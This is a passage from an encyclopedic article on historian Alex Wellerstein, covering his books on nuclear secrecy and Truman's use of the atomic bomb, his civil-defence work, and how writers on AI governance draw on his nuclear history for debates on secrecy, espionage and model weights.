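Wellerstein has never held a security clearance. He told D'Agostino that the government probably wouldn't give him one, and that he wouldn't want it anyway because he sees "no inherent value in knowing something without being able to share it". A clearance would have let him see more but restricted what he could publish. In the book's introduction, quoted in Inference, he accepts that his account has gaps because he lacks a clearance, but says he can share what he found "with impunity".

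Instead, he used archives, interviews and requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Many documents were still secret only because nobody had reviewed them, so a request was sometimes enough to get them released. In one case an agency sent him two copies of the same guide to what should be classified. Different officials had censored them and cut slightly different passages, so he could sometimes recover the full text by combining the copies. Most of what he recovered was boring technical detail.

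Harris sees the book as evidence for one of its own claims, that nuclear knowledge is very hard to keep secret. That seems right for the history of the secrecy system, but the book is weaker evidence about weapons designs, because neither Wellerstein nor his readers can tell how much remains hidden.

### Whether secrecy worked

In the book, Wellerstein says he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works and may never know. But Shapin quotes him as saying elsewhere that the US could drop all its secrecy tomorrow and "the world would not measurably become more dangerous".

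His main reason is that written information is rarely enough to build a bomb. A country also needs skilled people and a huge industrial effort, whereas the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. The Soviets used Fuchs's information mainly to guide and check their own research. Wellerstein also thinks that when countries fail to get the bomb, the usual causes are cost, politics, treaties or sabotage rather than a lack of information. He told D'Agostino that the best argument for secrecy is that it might slow a country down and leave more time for diplomacy. He doesn't consider this argument crazy, although evidence for it is hard to find.

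He also explained why secrets accumulate. An official deciding whether to release a technical fact usually sees only a modest benefit, such as helping some physics research. The worst case is that the fact helps a terrorist or a hostile state, so it seems reasonable to wait. But thousands of these decisions produce a huge collection of secrets, and people come to believe they can't know enough to discuss nuclear policy. Wellerstein thinks this helped the American stockpile grow so large. His argument doesn't depend on officials being foolish or malicious, and he says he mostly found fairly reasonable people in the files, often disagreeing with one another.

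### Praise and criticism

Shapin called the book "a stunning achievement", and the Federation of American Scientists expected it to become the definitive work on its subject. Wilson especially admired its account of the officials who administered secrecy day to day.

The most substantial criticism came from the historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry in the roundtable. They complained that the book doesn't reach 1950 until page 233 and then rushes through later decades, and wanted a bolder conclusion from someone who knew so much. They also thought Wellerstein had dismissed international control of the bomb too quickly. He concentrated on the physicist Niels Bohr, who was bad at persuading politicians, although other people had proposals too. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduced the roundtable, replied that Stalin's government was very unlikely to accept international control. She is probably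 right, but a fuller account would have helped readers judge whether the American proposals had any chance.

Lebovic and Mistry also objected to his treatment of anti-secrecy. They thought he made amateur bomb researchers stand in for critics of secrecy in general and gave too little attention to the Reagan administration's new restrictions, which made the activists look like the extremists. The reviewer for the Federation of American Scientists had a related complaint about his treatment of the Openness Initiative of Hazel O'Leary, who became energy secretary in 1993. O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the weapons-grade plutonium stockpile, among much else. The reviewer, who had been peripherally involved in the initiative, considered it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since Smyth's report but agreed that its lasting effect was limited.

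Wellerstein replied in the roundtable that he had struggled with the book's pacing. He gave the early years more space because choices made then limited what later people could do, and because he had better access to internal documents from that time. He also saw some truth in the charge that he was too charitable to the people who ran the system. He had spent less time on the harms of secrecy because many other writers had already covered them.

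### *The Most Awful Responsibility*, 2025

Wellerstein's second book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, came out in December 2025. He had been working on its central idea for at least ten years. In 2015 he gave a talk at Stevens about how a debate over the city of Kyoto had affected President Truman's understanding of Hiroshima, and in 2020 he published a chapter called "The Kyoto Misconception".

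Historians have long argued about why Truman used the bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) lists the main explanations. Henry Stimson, secretary of war in 1945, defended the bombings two years later as a military necessity. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz presented them as diplomacy directed at the Soviet Union, and later historians emphasized hatred of the Japanese. Wellerstein accepts that all of these may have played a part. But he thinks historians have skipped the earlier question of how far Truman understood what was about to happen and whether he made a decision at all. When Truman became president in April 1945, the project was already running without him, and he mostly let it continue.

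Truman's one real intervention concerned Kyoto, which military planners had put at the top of their target list. Stimson wanted to spare the city because of its cultural importance. Wellerstein argues that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing Hiroshima was a military installation rather than a city.

The key document is the journal Truman kept at the Potsdam Conference in July 1945. He wrote that he and Stimson had agreed to aim at military objectives, at "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children". Wellerstein told Thomas that he had seen the passage many times before he considered it as a record of the conversation about Kyoto. He then found it more plausible that Truman had written down what he thought they had decided than that Truman was deceiving himself or posterity.

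He then checked every documented contact between Truman and the people planning the attacks. He found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order for the bombings, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* also notes that Stimson's notes of his briefings never indicate that he told Truman civilians would be killed, and that a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base". If Wellerstein is right, Truman probably believed his own public statement that Hiroshima was a military base.

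Wellerstein also argues that Truman did not know a second bomb was coming. The sample announcement shows that someone had presented Nagasaki to him as a possible target, but not that he expected two attacks. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombings to stop unless he personally approved another, and spoke of his horror at killing so many people. The order fits Wellerstein's account well, but it would also fit a president who had known roughly what was planned and was shocked by the results.

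Much of the case depends on what is missing from the documents, and Truman surely had conversations that nobody wrote down. Wellerstein admits this, but thinks historians have often filled such gaps with whatever makes sense in hindsight. He also thinks people can half-understand something, and compares this to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that there was no single moment when anyone discovered oxygen. Truman might therefore have heard facts about Hiroshima without grasping what they meant. This possibility makes the interpretation more believable but harder to test.

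The rest of the book follows the consequences. Truman resisted giving the military custody of atomic weapons and kept the power to order their use for himself. During the Korean War he transferred a small number of weapons to the military. Wellerstein sees this as part of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed support for the military as he planned to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, a popular commander whose language and actions alarmed him. Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century". This is a surprising description of someone who approved the hydrogen bomb and greatly expanded the arsenal, and it depends on giving more weight to Truman's never using the weapons again.

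Ross found the interpretation of the bombings original and compelling, but thought the account of 1945 to 1950 moved too quickly. He also wanted Wellerstein to trace Truman's influence through later presidents. This is an important gap, because the claim that Truman established a lasting norm against using nuclear weapons depends on what his successors did.

In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder found the case about Kyoto strong. Lauder, who worked for the CIA and as an arms control negotiator, was surprised that Wellerstein did not cite Warner Schilling's well-known article on the hydrogen bomb decision. Schilling argued that presidents tend to make the smallest decision they can to keep their options open, which would have supported Wellerstein's account. Lauder also thought the book introduced some important people too briefly. Neither reviewer rejected its main claim about Hiroshima. Wellerstein's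 page of reviews for *The Most Awful Responsibility* has more praise, including from the war historian Lawrence Freedman, but Wellerstein chose those reviews himself, so the page is a poor guide to how much historians disagree.

### Civil defence, teaching and honours

From 2017 to 2020, Wellerstein and his Stevens colleague Kristyn Karl led Reinventing Civil Defense, a project with a $500,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. In a 2019 *Washington Post* article, Wellerstein, Karl and Ashley Lytle argued that people might survive a nuclear explosion but die because they didn't know how to respond. NUKEMAP's estimates of how many people in a city might survive an attack support this argument.

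At Stevens he has taught The Nuclear Era, The End of the World and, with Nicholas O'Brien, a class on developing games for civil defence. He has also been making *Oregon Road '83*, a video game about the aftermath of a nuclear war, modelled partly on the educational game *Oregon Trail*. In 2024 he started the blog *Doomsday Machines*, where he writes about how people have imagined and planned for life after a catastrophe. It had about 4,200 subscribers that November.

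In 2022 the History of Science Society gave him its Joseph H. Hazen Education Prize, which recognizes outstanding teaching in the field. Wellerstein writes in *Teaching* that the society chose him for bringing the history of science to a broad public. The same year he won the Jess H. Davis Memorial Award, which Stevens gives for excellent research. In 2025 he received the Stevens Distinguished Teaching Faculty Award, the highest teaching award that the institute's students choose.

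His Truman book won the 2026 Harry S. Truman Book Award, a $5,000 prize for the best book in a two-year period about Truman's life or career between 1945 and 1953. In the Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026), Wellerstein said he was especially humbled to win because his interpretation of Truman was so different from the standard ones.

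## His work in discussions of AI policy, 2013–2026

Wellerstein's essay that bears most directly on AI policy, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), does not mention AI. He wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists after raising the subject on his blog in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2012). By April 2012 he had a Google alert for the phrase "Manhattan Project", and through it he saw somebody call for a new one more or less every day. People wanted Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. Judging by Google's collection of digitized books, such calls were rare during the Cold War and multiplied after the Soviet Union fell. Wellerstein asked what these people would get if someone took them seriously.

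### What a Manhattan Project involves

Above all, they would get secrecy. Nobody called publicly for an American atomic bomb during the war, and the project's security staff would have silenced anyone who did. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote privately to President Roosevelt in 1939, and well-connected insiders later turned a small committee into an industrial programme. Bush kept Congress out, telling Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He had guessed the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. At its peak the project employed almost one American in a thousand, most of whom did not know what they were making.

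Wellerstein's more serious complaint is that the project's purpose changed with almost no debate. The US began work on the bomb to deter Germany, which never had a real production programme, but used it on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people considered how to use the weapon, and they gave little thought to what would happen after the war. Near the end, a group of scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously. The project's secrecy also failed to keep out Soviet spies.

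*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on December 4, 2026, draws a more hopeful lesson for AI developers from the same history, which is that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Wellerstein's essay suggests that their influence depends on timing. Szilard could help to start a programme in 1939 because none existed yet, but the Chicago scientists could not redirect one that was almost finished.

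Wellerstein makes one exception in the essay, accepting that another Manhattan Project might make sense against an existential threat as great as the one people feared from a Nazi atomic bomb. Supporters of an American AI project could claim this exception because they fear what will happen if a rival develops advanced AI first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites some official comparisons between AI efforts and the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November, President Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI for scientific research.

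Other writers have made Wellerstein's objection. The Scientific American blog post *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* applies his argument to large government science projects in general. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* criticizes Trump's comparison and suggests Apollo and the Human Genome Project as better comparisons. Wellerstein discussed both projects in 2013, but they are obvious alternatives, so the overlap is poor evidence of his influence.

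His argument applies only partly to Genesis, which is a public programme. The department has published a list of 26 research challenges, and Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. The argument would apply much more strongly to a secret government project to build the most advanced AI. The people running it would also face the problem that American leaders had with Germany. Those leaders sincerely feared a German bomb, but they were wrong about how close it was, and the project continued after Germany was no longer the target.

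### Talks, grants and a concert in Chicago

After Grace's 2014 interview, Wellerstein's next documented contact with people who study AI risk was a talk in February 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with threats to humanity's survival. He lists it as "Secrecy and the Control of Science and Technology", with lessons from history and sociology.

In April 2019 Wellerstein gave an invited talk, *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, to the American Physical Society in Denver. In the abstract, he describes how physicists struggled to protect national security while letting research flourish, and offers lessons for using information controls on other new technologies that "may pose novel existential risks". People who worry about AI use this language, but they also use it about engineered viruses.

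That September he spoke at Stanford to a National Academies workshop about what nuclear history can teach people who govern science and technology. On June 15, 2023 he lectured on controlling "sensitive technology" to the summer study of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. None of the four talks has AI in its title. AI may well have come up at the JASON lecture, which took place the year after ChatGPT's launch, but that is only a guess.

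The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and also funds work on nuclear war, has given Wellerstein two grants, both for nuclear work. In 2016 it gave him $20,000 to estimate how cities would burn after a nuclear attack. For 2023–2025 it gave him $145,000 for TARGETMAP, his map of historical war plans, and a related project called OpenSIOP, after the Cold War name for the American nuclear war plan. Together the grants make up about 17 percent of the research funding listed on his CV.

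He was also at a July 2025 meeting in Chicago where nuclear experts briefed Nobel laureates on the risk of nuclear war. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a journalist went there to ask the experts about AI. At the closing concert, Wellerstein read from a 1999 speech by George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, the force that controlled America's nuclear bombers and missiles. Butler had insisted on examining all 12,500 targets in the war plan one by one, and the review shocked him. The journalist adds that an AI system could scan the targets in an instant but could not feel what Butler felt. The article quotes nothing from Wellerstein about AI.

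His curriculum vitae of February 2026 lists no publication on AI. The closest entry is a talk he gave at Stevens in April 2019 about cyberwar and nuclear war.

### How AI governance writers use his history

The most substantial use of Wellerstein's work in AI governance is in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a post on what Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project can teach people who want to protect AI research. It cites his book on nuclear secrecy for the government's reasons for publishing the Smyth Report in 1945. One reason was to set clear limits on what people could discuss, before journalists and tens of thousands of former employees set their own.

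The post also relies on him for the point that wartime security kept secrets from the Axis powers, Congress and the public but not from Soviet spies. It suggests that worrying about Congress may have distracted officials from the spies. It also attributes the failure to hostility between the FBI and army intelligence and to many of the best scientists' sympathy for the Soviet Union. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it guarded its secrets mainly from regulators and reporters.

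Another post, *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, uses NUKEMAP for a calculation. Wellerstein is also linked indirectly to AI policy discussions through Grace, who published a study of Szilard the year after she interviewed him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes that study among 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, but its text does not mention Wellerstein.

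Some writers on AI rely on historians other than Wellerstein for their nuclear history. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people keep working on a superintelligence that they think might destroy civilization, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Rhodes is a natural choice for the scientists' motives, though Wellerstein is more useful on the offices, laws and habits that governed their work.

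### Testing his advice on secrecy

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes a passage from the book in which Wellerstein advises other sciences that are considering secrecy. He warns that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that they may not stop a technology from spreading. He says secrecy might be justified, but only if other people are unlikely to discover the information independently, its harmful uses are large compared with its good ones, and someone can control it effectively. The passage refers to "these fields" without naming them, so it can't count as a statement about AI, though its conditions can be applied to AI research.

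Secrecy about the atomic bomb was vulnerable to independent discovery. Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, whom the post cites, thinks the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, argues that the Soviets checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time. The post counters that checking a design is probably easier than inventing one, which seems right. Even a short delay could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his bomb would deter the Americans.

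Secrecy also caused problems inside the government. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, Strategic Air Command made its war plans with little outside criticism. It dismissed doubts from analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, because they could not see its intelligence. By 1960 the US had about 18,000 nuclear weapons, totaling up to 27,000 megatons. The post uses NUKEMAP to estimate that 18,000 airbursts of 1.5 megatons each could scorch more than half of the Soviet wilderness. This is an upper limit, because the real weapons varied in size. Rivalry between the armed services would probably have produced an excessive arsenal anyway, but secrecy made it harder to point out the excess.

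AI research also faces the problem of independent discovery. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that many people can recreate a system from a research paper, but far fewer could have had the original idea. Keeping an idea secret might therefore work better than publishing it and keeping the program secret. But if progress comes mainly from making existing systems larger, there may be few ideas as valuable to a spy as the design of the plutonium bomb.

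Broad secrecy would sacrifice more benefits in AI than in nuclear power. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, whereas AI has applications across the whole economy. But this doesn't justify publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but it is much harder to stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Criminals exploited that trust when they used AI to imitate a chief executive.

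Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing that research would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not defend their own, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. They make an exception for basic facts about the size of explosions and the danger of fallout, which do help defenders. NUKEMAP gives the public these facts.

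AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in one obvious way, because it has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Kahn and Horowitz consider advanced computer chips the closest equivalent. A few companies make most of them, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models are software, so people can copy them indefinitely.

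This last difference limits how far Wellerstein's main reason for doubting nuclear secrecy applies to AI. He argues that written information is rarely enough to build a bomb, and contrasts the bomb with a computer virus. A trained AI model is closer to the virus. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has most of what they need to run it, though they still need computers. The Soviets had to build reactors and factories after they stole the bomb's design. So the nuclear record does little to justify leaving model weights unguarded, though it is a better reason to hesitate before making a whole field of research secret.

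Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in law in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects AI algorithms but not weights. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but also call such a system a classic "prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before publication. Wellerstein's history gives reason for caution, because in the *Progressive* case a trial judge temporarily blocked the hydrogen bomb article, but the government dropped the case before any higher court decided whether such a ban was lawful.

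Secrecy could also make AI less safe. Developers don't fully understand how their systems work, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy would make it harder to notice when a system has dangerous goals. But it also says that spying would probably make competitors more hostile and reduce the leader's advantage, leaving less time for safety work. It suggests that people concerned about AI safety should help prevent espionage, even if they don't care which company wins. Preventing espionage conflicts with openness, because secrecy is the most obvious defence against spies. A reasonable compromise would be to guard model weights closely while sharing what developers learn about risks, although some research on risks will also help attackers.

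### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually mention that both have peaceful and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale. Hatz's defence of the comparison depends less on such similarities. Researchers also borrow concepts from nuclear history. For example, under a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's data centres and other infrastructure.

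Hatz also thinks nuclear history provides warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Researchers conclude from this that rivals will reject any AI agreement that seems designed to preserve one country's lead. Hatz argues that differences between the technologies can also be instructive, for instance by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since both similarities and differences count in its favour.

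Kahn and Horowitz mostly object to copying nuclear institutions. They describe the system built around the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might change this, but call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". They would rather improve existing regulators and set standards, as countries do for aviation.

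These are good reasons not to create an IAEA for AI. They barely weaken Wellerstein's warnings, which are about how people behave once they control a secret. Officials can hide a project's costs or forget why they started it, whether or not it needs uranium.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray but finds one partly useful. The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, an arrangement whose origins Wellerstein traced to Truman, and the heads of leading AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But a president's order would kill directly, whereas the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it. Mallory Stewart, a former State Department official who spoke to Angry Planet in Chicago, thinks AI also differs from nuclear weapons because its basic capacity keeps changing while theirs stays much the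 same, so governments have to keep reassessing it.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that both sides oversimplify nuclear history. She disputes the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. Governments also took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA, and they chose controls that states would accept rather than the most reliable ones.
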